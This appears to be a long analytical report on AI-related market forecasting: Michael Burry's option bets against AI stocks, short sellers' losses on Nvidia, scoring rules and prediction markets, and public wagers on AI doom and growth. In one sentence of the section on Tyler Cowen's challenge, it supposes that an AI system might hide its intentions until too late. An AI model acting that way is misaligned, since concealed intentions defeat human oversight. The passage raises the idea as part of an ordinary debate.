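George Soros's firm started from a similar position but did the opposite. Its chief investment officer, Stanley Druckenmiller, said the firm had been too early in calling the end of the internet bubble in spring 1999. In the third quarter it raised technology from under 20% of its shares to about 60%, and new money came in. When the crash came, it still owned too many technology shares. Druckenmiller resigned in April 2000 and said: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Soros's firm still came out ahead of Tiger and stayed in business.

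### Michael Burry's bets against AI

Michael Burry, a closely watched AI sceptic, is an investor who made his name by betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. He nearly met Robertson's fate while waiting for those bets to pay off. His fund lost about 18% in 2006 while the S&P 500 rose, and when clients asked for their money back, he refused to release the part tied up in the mortgage bets. The bets made large profits the next year.

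His timing since then has been less impressive. On 31 January 2023 he posted "Sell." when the S&P 500 was at about 4,077. Two months later he wrote that he had been wrong. On 4 December 2026 the index was 79% higher than when he posted.

Burry's argument about AI is a business forecast. In posts in November 2025, he argued that the big cloud companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. A chip that lasts three years costs twice as much per year as one that lasts six. He estimated that the companies would understate this cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle would be overstating its profits by about 27% and Meta by about 21%. Even if he is right, the costs will take years to show up, and his argument includes no date for a fall in the shares.

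On 3 November 2025 Burry's firm, Scion Asset Management, reported that at the end of September it had held puts on 5 million shares of Palantir, which sells data and AI software, and 1 million Nvidia shares. The filing valued them at $912 million and $187 million, and news outlets described a bet of more than $1 billion, but Scion had paid $9.2 million for the Palantir puts.

The SEC's rules make a manager report an option as if it were the shares it covers. Palantir closed September at $182.42, and 5 million shares at that price are worth $912 million. Burry posted that he had bought 50,000 contracts, each covering 100 shares, at $1.84 a share:

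50,000 × 100 × $1.84 = $9.2 million

The reported figure was 99 times the most he could lose on Palantir. The puts gave him the right to sell Palantir shares at $50 in 2027. If he held them until they expired, he would profit only if the share price fell below $48.16, which was 74% below its September level. If the shares became worthless, he would make about $241 million.

An owner can also sell a put at a profit long before that. Its price rises when the share falls or when investors expect bigger swings. In the earlier example, if the expected yearly standard deviation rose from 50% to 70%, the price of the one-year put would rise from $17 to $25 with no change in the share price.

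Burry had already decided to stop managing other people's money. In a letter dated 27 October 2025, he told clients that he would return almost all of it by the end of the year, because his view of what shares were worth was "not now, and has not been for some time, in sync with the markets". Scion had managed about $155 million that spring, so the Palantir puts would have cost about 6% of that.

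After that, no client could withdraw money from a losing bet, which removed the problem that ended Tiger. Burry started a newsletter, Cassandra Unchained, at $379 a year, and earns subscription fees whether or not his trades work. The firm also stopped making quarterly filings, so most public information about his trades in 2026 comes from what he chooses to publish.

In January 2026 Burry disclosed that he held puts on Oracle and had also sold its shares short during the previous six months. He criticised the company's spending on data centres. In June he compared the rally in chip shares to the dot-com bubble and announced short positions in Nvidia and other companies, according to The Korea Daily's *Michael Burry* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Nix (2026) reported in *Michael Burry verkauft Nvidia- und Palantir-Puts* that he sold puts on Nvidia and Palantir in September.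 In October he replaced most of his bets against single companies with puts on the Nasdaq 100 and on a fund that holds semiconductor shares.

By mid-November, Burry had dated the market's peak to October. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Behold the Bull-Trap* that he likened that month's high to March 2000 and doubled his Nasdaq 100 puts. He had already compared the market to 2000 in June, when prices still had months to rise, so October was at least his second candidate for the peak. He closed the bet in about two weeks, whereas the Nasdaq took more than two and a half years to reach its low after March 2000.

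On Friday 20 November, when Nvidia fell for the seventh trading day in a row, Michael Burry sold half of his Nvidia and semiconductor puts at a substantial profit, according to 钛媒体's *“大空头”投资者迈克尔·伯里减持英伟达看跌期权*, a Chinese news item. He also bought Nvidia call options that day. 金融界's *“大空头”Burry最新持仓* (2026), which draws on an account that tracks his trades, reports that by Tuesday he had sold 75% of the Nvidia puts, all the semiconductor puts and half of the Nasdaq 100 puts, which ran until April 2027. On Wednesday he announced that he had sold the rest of the Nasdaq 100 puts. He said he was almost entirely positioned for shares to rise for the time being, with puts left only on Palantir and the insurer MetLife.

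Some of this was luck. Burry sold his puts on the Friday, so he avoided losing money on them when Jensen Huang returned on the Monday and Nvidia's shares jumped. By Wednesday the calls had doubled in value. Neither result required him to be right about chips, depreciation or AI.

He stopped partly because of the cost of puts. 金融界's *“大空头”突然转向* (2026) reports that, with investors expecting large swings, he found them expensive even on fairly stable companies with only indirect links to AI. He still expects Nvidia to fall in the long run and plans to short it again when optimism returns and the price nears $200. For now he resembles the investor in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, who thinks a share is overpriced but holds a position that gains if it rises.

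| Position | Reported size | What happened next | Burry's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts on S&P 500 and Nasdaq 100 funds, June 2023 | $1.6bn of shares | Both funds fell 3–4% by the end of September | Closed by then; not published |
| Puts on a semiconductor fund, September 2023 | $47m of shares | Fund rose about 22% by the end of the year | Closed by then; probably a loss |
| Nvidia puts, March 2025 | $98m of shares | Fell 13% by 4 April, then rose to 46% above its March price by the end of June | Closed by then; depends on the day |
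| Palantir puts, September 2025 | $912m of shares, cost $9.2m | Sold some puts in September 2026, still held some in November | Loss cannot exceed $9.2m; gain unknown |
| Nvidia puts, September 2025 | $187m of shares | Sold Nvidia puts in September and November 2026 | Not published in dollars |
| Oracle puts and short sale, by January 2026 | Unknown | Shares at their lowest in over three years on 4 December | Closed by 25 November; not published |
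| Nvidia and semiconductor puts, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Sold from 20 November | Profit on the first half; size unknown |
| Nasdaq 100 puts, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Index briefly 20% below its October high on 25 November | Sold that week; size of profit unknown |
| Nvidia calls, 20 November 2026 | Unknown | Nvidia rose 33% on 23 November | Doubled by 25 November |

The first three rows come from Scion's filings, which show its holdings only on the last day of each quarter. They omit the price Burry paid, the date he sold and any short sales. The filings would look the same whether he sold the Nvidia puts he held in March 2025 in the first week of April, probably for a good profit, or waited until late June and probably lost nearly all the money he had put into them.

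The record after 2025 has different gaps. 金融界 reports that Burry held about 25% of his portfolio in cash, a good part of it from profits on puts, so the autumn trades made money. Outsiders don't know how much he staked on the earlier puts or how large the portfolio is, so they can't work out whether his bets against AI have made money overall. He also sold before the fall of 4 December.

### What short sellers have made and lost in total

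Firms such as S3 Partners and Ortex estimate short sellers' combined profits and losses by multiplying the number of shares on loan by the change in price. S3 Partners estimated that short sellers of US shares lost about $195 billion in 2023, including about $11 billion on Nvidia. Ortex estimated that short sellers made about $6.6 billion on Nvidia on 27 January 2025, the day of the DeepSeek fall.

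The same method gives a rough figure for Nvidia over the whole period. Short sellers have typically borrowed about 1% of its shares, or roughly 250 million after adjusting for share splits. The table assumes this number never changed.

| Period | Nvidia's share price | Short sellers' estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $14.61 to $49.52 | −$8.7bn |
| 2024 | $49.52 to $134.29 | −$21.2bn |
| 2025 | $134.29 to $186.50 | −$13.1bn |
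| 2026, to 5 November | $186.50 to about $181.65 | +$1.2bn |

On these figures, short sellers lost about $43 billion in three years and had recovered about 3% of it by 5 November 2026. The method gives a gain of about $6.0 billion for the DeepSeek day, fairly close to Ortex's figure. Its estimate of the 2023 loss is below S3 Partners', presumably because more shares were on loan that year. Nvidia short sellers' best day in 2025 earned them about half of what they lost over the whole year.

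Sceptics who bet against the whole chip industry had the same experience. Even after the PHLX Semiconductor Index fell steeply on 5 November 2026, someone who had shorted it at the end of 2022 and never adjusted the position was still down about 256% of the original stake, and someone who had waited until the end of 2025 was down about 27%. Those who shorted it in early October 2026 were well ahead.

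These totals are a crude measure of how sceptics have done. They leave out put options, which Burry used for most of his bets. They also include short sellers who are not sceptical of AI, such as a fund that owns AMD and shorts Nvidia because it expects AMD to do better, or one that shorts chip shares to protect a much larger holding of them. Such a fund can lose money on the short sale and still profit overall.

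## Does having money at stake make forecasts better?

Short sellers of Nvidia lost roughly $43 billion between 2023 and 2025, while a columnist who shared their opinion but made no trades lost no money. Many people think the short sellers' forecasts are more trustworthy because short sellers have skin in the game, meaning they lose something if they are wrong. Nassim Taleb popularised the phrase in a 2018 book.

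Having money at stake may improve forecasts in four ways. It may encourage people to say what they believe, because they should expect to lose money on bets they doubt. It may reward effort, because someone who studies a question harder can win more. It may drive out uninformed people, who lose money until they stop betting. A bet also leaves a dated record, which is harder to reinterpret later than an opinion.

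### What a bet reveals

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US output per person would rise by at least 15% within a year, after inflation, by the end of 2033. According to the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000. The probability at which neither side expects to gain is:

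implied probability = 60,000 ÷ (60,000 + 240,000) = 20%

Accepting these odds showed that MacAskill's side put the chance above 20% and Moll's side put it below 20%, but not how far apart their estimates were.

Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, published their own estimates along with their odds. In 2025 Remmelt, who wants to organise communities against the AI companies, staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus, an experienced trader, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. The odds imply a chance of 16.7%. Remmelt put it at about 25% and Marcus at about 4%, so both expected to gain:

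Remmelt: 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = +$2,500

Marcus: 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = +$3,800

Remmelt later lowered the estimate to one in eight, which turns the expected gain into an expected loss of $1,250, but kept the bet. A bet shows what someone believed when they made it, and they may have changed their mind since.

Remmelt also described the bet as a hedge, because a crash would be the best time to have money for organising. People who insure a house also accept a bet they expect to lose, so the odds a bettor accepts show what they believe only if their only aim is to make money.

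### Honest probabilities without a wager

A scoring rule can also reward honesty, without anyone staking money. ProbabilityFootball, an online contest, asked entrants for the probability that each team would win and scored them like this:

score = 100 − 400 × (probability given to the losing team)²

Suppose an entrant believes that a team has a 70% chance.

| Stated probability | Score if the team wins | Score if it loses | Average score, if 70% is right |
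|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 36 | −44 | 12 |
| 70% | 64 | −96 | 16 |
| 90% | 96 | −224 | 0 |
| 100% | 100 | −300 | −20 |

An entrant who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening does best by stating 70%. Misstating a belief lowers the score by an average of 400 × (stated probability − believed probability)² points, so the penalty is small for a slight exaggeration but grows quickly for larger ones. Statisticians call a rule under which people do best by stating what they believe a proper scoring rule.

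Many natural-looking scoring rules encourage people to misstate their beliefs. If the contest had awarded one point for each percentage point given to the winner, an entrant who believed the chance was 70% would average 58 points by stating 70% and 70 points by stating 100%, so everyone would claim to be certain. Even a proper rule can fail to encourage honesty when only the top few entrants win a prize. Someone who has to beat 2,000 people gains nothing from a good average score, so they have reason to exaggerate and hope to be lucky.

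Proper scoring therefore provides the first and fourth parts of the skin-in-the-game argument without any money at stake. It does not show whether people try as hard for points as for cash.

### Real money, play money and polls

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared two exchanges that traded contracts on American football games. TradeSports used real money, with an average of $7,530 changing hands on each contract, while NewsFutures used play money. For each of 208 games between September and December 2003, the researchers took the last price before noon on game day.

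The two exchanges were about equally accurate. The average error, meaning the probability given to the team that lost, was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About two thirds of each exchange's favourites won, as their prices implied. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in the ProbabilityFootball contest, where the two entries averaged 12.4 points a game, compared with 9.3 for the average entrant. According to Siemroth, they finished sixth and eighth out of almost 2,000.

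Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suspect that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence over the price to rich people, who may have inherited their wealth. On a play-money exchange, traders can become rich only by forecasting well. A trader who used either exchange's prices to trade on the other would have made a profit of 4.8% or 8.0%, depending on which exchange they traded on, so each exchange's prices probably reflected some information that the other's did not.

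This is good evidence that people can forecast well without risking their savings, but it doesn't show that incentives are unnecessary. The richest NewsFutures players could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, and some had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance, which takes dedication. Football is also easy to forecast, with plenty of public information and a result within hours. Servan-Schreiber worked for NewsFutures and so had an interest in the result. In a comment reproduced by Econlib (2017), he still held that very little data supported an advantage for real money. The paid players in Elm Wealth's experiment did better than the website's players, who used imaginary dollars, but they also had more training.

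Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger test on harder questions. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or polls to forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Traders competed for a ranking based on earnings. People in the polls stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and the organisers ranked them by Brier score, a proper scoring rule based on squared errors.

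Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts, but less accurate than the team polls once the researchers combined the forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. Penn Almanac quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, saying that markets should in theory "always win". The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, which matters for AI because many of the disputed forecasts concern the next decade.

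*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that small groups of proven forecasters beat larger crowds, while markets and polls were statistically tied. Choosing good forecasters mattered more than choosing between markets and polls. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), traders stated a probability every time they traded. When combined by an algorithm, these probabilities were at least as accurate as the market's prices, and adding them to the prices beat the prices alone. The traders therefore knew things that their bets had not revealed, which should not happen if a bet is the best way to find out what someone thinks.

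The third part of the argument, that losses drive out uninformed traders, has a drawback. Trading on a prediction market only moves money from losers to winners, so if the uninformed leave, informed traders lose their reward for doing research. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Five open questions about prediction markets* (2006), worried most about how to attract uninformed traders, since gamblers have more exciting games and savers earn better returns on Wall Street.

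### Managers who own their own funds

Fund managers provide a test with larger sums. Since 2005 the SEC has required American mutual funds to disclose, in broad bands, how much each manager has invested in the fund. Khorana, Servaes and Wedge (2007), in *Portfolio Manager Ownership and Fund Performance*, used these disclosures and found that more than half of the managers owned nothing in their own funds. Funds whose managers owned a stake later performed better, after adjusting for risk. Each additional 0.01% of the fund that a manager owned was associated with about 0.03 percentage points of extra yearly return.

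The stake may not have caused the better performance. A manager who expects the fund to do well has good reason to buy into it, and managers of successful funds have more money to invest. Either way, a manager's stake is a useful sign for someone choosing a fund. But if it is only a sign, forcing an indifferent manager to invest would not improve performance.

Large stakes have not prevented disasters. The partners of Long-Term Capital Management lost about $1.9 billion of their own money in 1998. Their stake was good evidence that they believed in their trades and a strong reason to be careful, but they still borrowed too much.

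### When a stake distorts the forecast

A stake is most informative when someone takes it. Afterwards, the owner gains if others come to agree, and so has a reason to persuade them. When Aschenbrenner published his $1 trillion revenue forecast in November 2026, his fund had a large part of its money in Anthropic shares. He very probably believed the forecast, but he would have had the same reason to publish it if he hadn't. Even frightening forecasts can help shareholders. According to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), some investors welcomed the attention Anthropic's warnings were getting before its listing.

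People who manage other people's money can earn more from an investment that loses their clients money on average. Suppose clients put $100 million into a fund, and the manager keeps 20% of any profit but bears none of the losses. One investment is certain to gain 5%. Another is equally likely to gain 40% or lose 40%. The safe investment pays the manager $1 million. The gamble pays the manager $8 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $4 million, while the clients lose an average of $4 million after the fee.

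The manager's own stake helps only if it is very large. With *S* million dollars of their own in the fund, the manager earns an average of 1 + 0.05 × *S* million dollars from the safe investment and still averages $4 million from the gamble. The safe investment therefore pays better only when the stake exceeds $60 million. A manager who worried about losing the clients or disliked risk would prefer the safe investment at a smaller stake.

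Some evidence suggests that managers respond to such incentives. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) studied 334 growth-oriented mutual funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year raised their risk more in the second half than funds that were ahead, presumably because a strong finish attracts new clients, while falling slightly further behind loses few existing ones. Busse (2001) found no such effect using daily returns, so the size of the problem in mutual funds is uncertain.

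Brokerage analysts have their careers at stake. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages from 1983 to 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious employer. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus did better, because optimistic forecasts help a brokerage win trading and share-issue business. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, when analysts covered companies whose shares their brokerage had helped to sell, and across the industry in the late 1990s.

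That makes brokers' forecasts least reliable when investors most need them. Anthropic's listing brought a lot of business to the banks that sold the shares, so their analysts' forecasts for AI companies deserve more suspicion than those of Canaccord, which had no part in the sale.

### People who called the last extreme event

Some people earn a lot of money and a great reputation by correctly predicting one extreme event, such as a crash. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and professional economic forecasts collected by the *Wall Street Journal*.

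A forecaster who overreacts to every signal makes many extreme forecasts, so some of them come true. For example, two forecasters might each make predictions for the same 100 quarters, five of which contain a crash.

| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes forecast | 4 | 30 |
| Forecasts that came true | 2 | 4 |
| False alarms | 2 | 26 |
| Crashes missed | 3 | 1 |
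| Total errors | 5 | 27 |

The overreacting forecaster makes more than five times as many errors but predicts twice as many crashes. If the two types were equally common, two thirds of those who predicted any given crash would be overreacting forecasters. An investor who took advice after a crash from people who had predicted it would mostly be listening to the worse forecasters.

Denrell (2013) reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that, in *Wall Street Journal* data on interest rates and inflation, the forecasters closest to the conventional view were the most accurate overall. Those who had made one or two spectacular calls got the credit for wisdom. A critic at Daily Speculations objected that the data ran only from 2002 to 2005, and questioned the unusual way Denrell and Fang had measured extreme forecasts. Three calm years give little support to a claim about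 crashes, so the logic of the model is stronger evidence than the field data.

The argument applies to optimists too. Someone who forecast in 2022 that Nvidia would become the world's most valuable company, and bought its shares, would have made the same profit on them whether they understood AI unusually well or had made similar forecasts about several other companies.

The Yale economist Irving Fisher backed an extreme forecast with his own fortune. On 15 October 1929 he said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". Eight days later he told a group of bankers that prices had still not caught up with real values. The market fell 13% on 28 October and another 12% the next day. Morningstar reports that Fisher had put most of his money into Remington Rand, an office equipment company that sold a filing system he had invented, and had borrowed to buy the shares.

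When Irving Fisher's lender made a margin call, he paid it and bought more shares. In February 1930 he also published a book defending his optimism about the market. By 1933 Remington Rand had fallen from $59 to $1. Fisher lost his house as a result and owed his sister-in-law $750,000. He was clearly sincere, but his stake did not make him more accurate. It may have made him slower to change his mind, since admitting the mistake would have meant admitting that he was ruined.

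### Tyler Cowen's challenge

Cowen has used the skin-in-the-game argument against people who predict that AI will cause a catastrophe, saying that if they mean it, they should be betting on a fall in share prices. Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) lists ten replies he had heard from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and many of whom worry about AI. He called the replies "first-order wrong" and advised people who fear an AI catastrophe to keep buying puts with a small share of their wealth. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026) suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts with strike prices well below the current price, while keeping the rest of one's savings invested.

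One reply is that traders profit from foresight when others come to agree with them, which may not happen in an AI catastrophe. Someone who foresees a pandemic makes money once everybody agrees that there is one, but if AI killed everyone quickly, there might never be time for others to agree. Cowen answers that most bad scenarios include a period of public alarm, when the owner of a put option could sell it at a profit. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he adds that anyone who expects no alarm is predicting that years of new evidence will persuade nobody, so it is odd for them to be so sure already.

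Cowen is right about slow catastrophes. But a person can reasonably believe that an AI system would hide its intentions until it was too late, and evidence that persuades some people may not persuade the traders who set prices. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, initially thought this reply might be wrong but came to agree with it. Krishnan thinks that someone who can't say what will happen or when has very little to bet on.

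Cowen's answer also assumes that alarm about AI would push share prices down. Axios reports the opposite argument, that if AI looks dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. The share price falls of 2026 followed news about revenue, interest rates and regulation, and fear of extinction has so far not been a reason for investors to sell.

The most common reply is that people who fear AI expect it to be extremely profitable before any catastrophe. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it kills everyone, so he sees nothing to short. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, makes the same point. The people most worried about AI safety had given him bullish advice, such as buying Nvidia, and that advice had paid off. They share the optimists' forecast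 of AI's capabilities, and the investors who disagree with them are those who think AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for them that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

Cowen replies that his critics can own shares and buy puts as well. Whether they should depends on how the catastrophe would arrive. Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reposts a portfolio model from the blog Model Thinking that divides savings between a safe bond, an AI share and another share. In the model, a higher risk of death makes the saver spend more now but does not change how they should divide the rest, because death makes all three assets equally useless. This result requires the shares' average return and risk to stay constant until the end. That assumption rules out the crash Cowen expects before the end, which is what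 he and his critics disagree about.

The cost of waiting is easier to calculate. If the S&P 500's returns ordinarily have a yearly standard deviation of 25% and the interest rate is 4%, the Black–Scholes formula gives a price of about $1.64 for a one-year put option, the right to sell an index holding now worth $100 for $80. If the index halves by the end of the year, the put pays $30, about 18 times its cost. It pays nothing unless the index falls by more than 20%.

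break-even chance of a halving = 1.64 ÷ 30 = 5.5% a year

A 5.5% chance each year compounds to about 43% over ten years (1 − 0.945¹⁰). When volatility is high, with a standard deviation of 35%, the same put costs about $4 and the break-even chance rises to 13% a year. Ordinary crashes, or selling during a panic, could make the puts profitable at lower chances than these. Even so, someone who sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this decade can sincerely turn down the puts as a poor bet. Someone who puts the chance at 85% and expects the public to notice in time has a much harder time answering the challenge.

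Following the advice would have lost money so far. Someone who bought one-year puts 20% below the index each October from 2024 would have seen the first two expire worthless, unless they sold during the panic of April 2025, while the S&P 500 gained about a quarter. This is weak evidence about whether the catastrophe will happen, because few of these people had predicted it for 2025 or 2026.

### Public wagers on AI

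Private bets can avoid the problem that nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world. The economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, pays the pessimist first and gets the money back with interest if humanity survives. He paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who predicts that AI will destroy humanity, in return for $200 plus inflation on 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He later paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500 on the same date (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Colbourn had already accepted a larger bet in April 2024. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* reports that his opponent, who put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. Colbourn owes twice that, plus inflation, if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

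These bets are loans that the pessimist does not have to repay if the world ends. If the pessimist could earn 2% a year after inflation elsewhere, the loan breaks even when:

chance of survival × 2 = 1.02^(years until repayment)

Yudkowsky's 13-year bet implies at least a 35% chance of doom, and Colbourn's bets, which run for less than four years, imply about 46%. Both estimates apply only if the pessimists enjoy the money before the end. A pessimist who sets aside the repayment gets almost nothing from the loan. Caplan says he has never met a predictor of doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years.

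Bets about AI capability have settled faster. In 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that AI would reach no more than one of a list of milestones by January 2026. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives the list, which included scoring above 80% on every subject in a broad knowledge test and above 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Barnett conceded the next year, and both of them paid. Barnett had meanwhile taken the optimist's side of a bet with Caplan (2023), who staked $500 in *AI Bet!* that no AI would earn As on five of his six latest midterms by January 2029, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams. Three months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, then the top mark on a new one that could not have been in its training data. Barnett was more optimistic than Caplan and more sceptical than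 the people who took the 2022 bet, but AI progressed faster than either his 2022 bet or Caplan's allowed.

The outcomes of the economic bets depend heavily on their wording. Remmelt and Marcus defined a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's yearly revenue below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone was about 40 times its threshold, so Remmelt will almost certainly lose. He had thought a crash in investment more plausible than a fall in subscriptions and wanted to use venture funding and Anthropic's valuation as criteria, but he and Marcus could not agree on how. If they had defined a crash by AI share prices, the result in autumn 2026 might have been much closer.

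In February 2026 the writer Fredrik deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the US economy would still be normal three years later. The conditions, as listed by zeshen, a member of the forum LessWrong, included unemployment staying at or below 18%, output staying between 30% below and 35% above its starting level, and no official occupational category losing half its jobs. Each sounds easy to meet, but deBoer had to meet them all. If there were ten independent conditions, each 95% likely, the chance of meeting all ten would be only 60%. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put deBoer's chance at 61%. Alexander balked at the terms, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026).

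Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to bet that AI would change the economy dramatically, for better or worse. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay him $5,000 if world output quadruples or halves from its 2024 level by the end of 2044, and Karnofsky agreed to pay Caplan $1,000 if it does neither.

| Forecast | For | Against | Chance the odds imply | Position on 4 December 2026 |
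|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ends the world by 2030 | Yudkowsky | Caplan | About 35% | Open |
| AI kills everyone by the end of 2027 | Colbourn | Opponent in the €10,000 bet | About 46% | Open |
| AI ends the world by 2030 | Colbourn | Caplan | About 46% | Open |
| At least two AI milestones by January 2026 | Several forum members | Barnett and Besiroglu | 50% | Barnett and Besiroglu paid early |
| AI earns As on five of six exams by January 2029 | Barnett | Caplan | 50% | As on both exams reported |
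| AI market crash by the end of 2026 | Remmelt | Marcus | 17% | Marcus almost certain to win |
| World output quadruples or halves by 2044 | Karnofsky | Caplan | 17% | Open |
| US output per person grows 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | MacAskill and two others | Moll and Ho | 20% | Open |

The optimists have won or are winning all three bets that are close to a result. But those bets come from a small group of people who like betting, and two of them depended on the same model, GPT-4. The bets on extinction can only be settled in the sceptics' favour, because nobody would be left to settle them if the pessimists were right, and the two largest economic forecasts won't be resolved for years.

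The main benefit of the growth bet may be that it made Moll and MacAskill define what they were betting on. They had to agree that a rebound from a recession would not count, that official population figures must include only humans, and that a particular government data series would decide the result. Without such terms, two people could argue about "explosive growth" for years without finding out that they meant different things. The sums matter less. One commenter told Remmelt and Marcus that a stake signals seriousness only relative to what the bettor can afford.

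### What commentators risk instead

Most people who forecast AI in public hold no market position, though they do risk their reputation and audience. Krishnan compares this to a cheap call option, because a bold forecast does the forecaster little harm if it fails and can make them famous if it succeeds. For example, a commentator who forecasts a crash every year, with a 10% chance of being right each time, has a 52% chance of at least one success after seven years (1 − 0.9⁷). If readers remember a success and forget the failures, the commentator will probably gain a reputation despite being wrong about 90% of the time.

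Readers do not reliably punish inaccurate forecasts. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) scored the forecasts of 284 experts over about two decades and found that those the media consulted most were less accurate than the others. Confident people with one big idea make better interviews than people who qualify their answers. An AI commentator who lives on subscriptions, whether optimist or sceptic, has a similar reason to sound certain.

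When a damaged reputation does hurt forecasters' careers, they can become too timid. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than established ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after bold ones. The inexperienced analysts responded by staying closer to the consensus. An analyst early in their career who thinks that investors badly overrate a chipmaker may therefore publish a number only slightly below everyone else's, and readers learn little from it that they couldn't learn from the share price.

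A public record of scored probabilities would give commentators a stake in being right without risking bankruptcy or relying on audiences to remember what they said. They would have to attach a number and a date to each forecast, as the parties to the growth bet did, because a forecast without them, such as "the AI bubble will burst", can never be proved wrong.

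## What an investor who followed AI commentators would have earned

Few AI commentators attach a number or a date to their predictions, so a reader who wants to act on them has to decide what to trade and when. Someone who read in March 2024 that AI had peaked could have sold Nvidia, moved everything into cash, shorted the Nasdaq Composite or done nothing. Anyone testing the advice has to pick one of these responses, and that choice can determine whether the advice looks good or bad.

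### Turning an opinion into a portfolio

A test needs a start date, a trading rule, a benchmark, an end date and an allowance for costs. The start date sets the starting price, which must be one a reader could have got. If an article comes out in the evening and the shares open 10% higher the next morning, a test that assumes a purchase at the previous close includes a gain no reader made. Tests therefore usually start from the first closing price after publication.

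The trading rule sets what the reader buys or sells, and how much. "AI is a bubble" might mean selling chip shares or selling everything, and the more the tester has to guess, the less the result reflects the commentator's judgement. The benchmark matters most for tips on single companies. A chipmaker that gains 40% has beaten an S&P 500 that gained 15%, but if chip shares as a group gained 60%, it was a poor tip. The end date should come from the forecast, or the tester should fix it before looking at prices. Costs add up with frequent trading. A reader who switches between shares and cash six times a year, and loses 0.3% each time, needs forecasts good enough to recover that 1.8% a year before gaining anything.

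William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, published 255 editorials predicting the stock market between 1903 and 1929. Alfred Cowles, an American investor, classified each as advice to buy, sell short or stay out. In *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933), Cowles calculated that a reader who followed Hamilton would have earned about 12% a year, compared with 15.5% from holding shares. Half of Hamilton's 90 changes of position made money and half lost it.

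Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, reassessed the same editorials and adjusted for risk. They estimated that an investor who followed Hamilton would have earned nearly the same return as the market, with smaller swings because the investor would have been out of shares part of the time. They concluded that Hamilton had some skill at timing the market.

### The general record of market advice

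Cowles also tested about 7,500 recommendations of individual shares that 16 financial services made between January 1928 and July 1932. A subscriber who followed them would have done 1.43% a year worse than the average share. Readers who acted on the whole-market forecasts of 24 publications would have done about 4% a year worse than someone who traded at random. A few of the 24 had good records, but when Cowles drew cards to generate random forecasts, the best publications did little better than the luckiest sets of cards. Cowles doubted that stock market forecasters could forecast.

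Later studies have found similarly poor results. CXO Advisory, an American research firm, collected 6,582 public forecasts of the US stock market by 68 well-known commentators and judged 47% of them correct. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation and Ranking of Market Forecasters*, gave more weight to specific and long-range forecasts in much the same data and found about 48% correct. Always forecasting a rise would probably have been more accurate, because the market rises more often than it falls.

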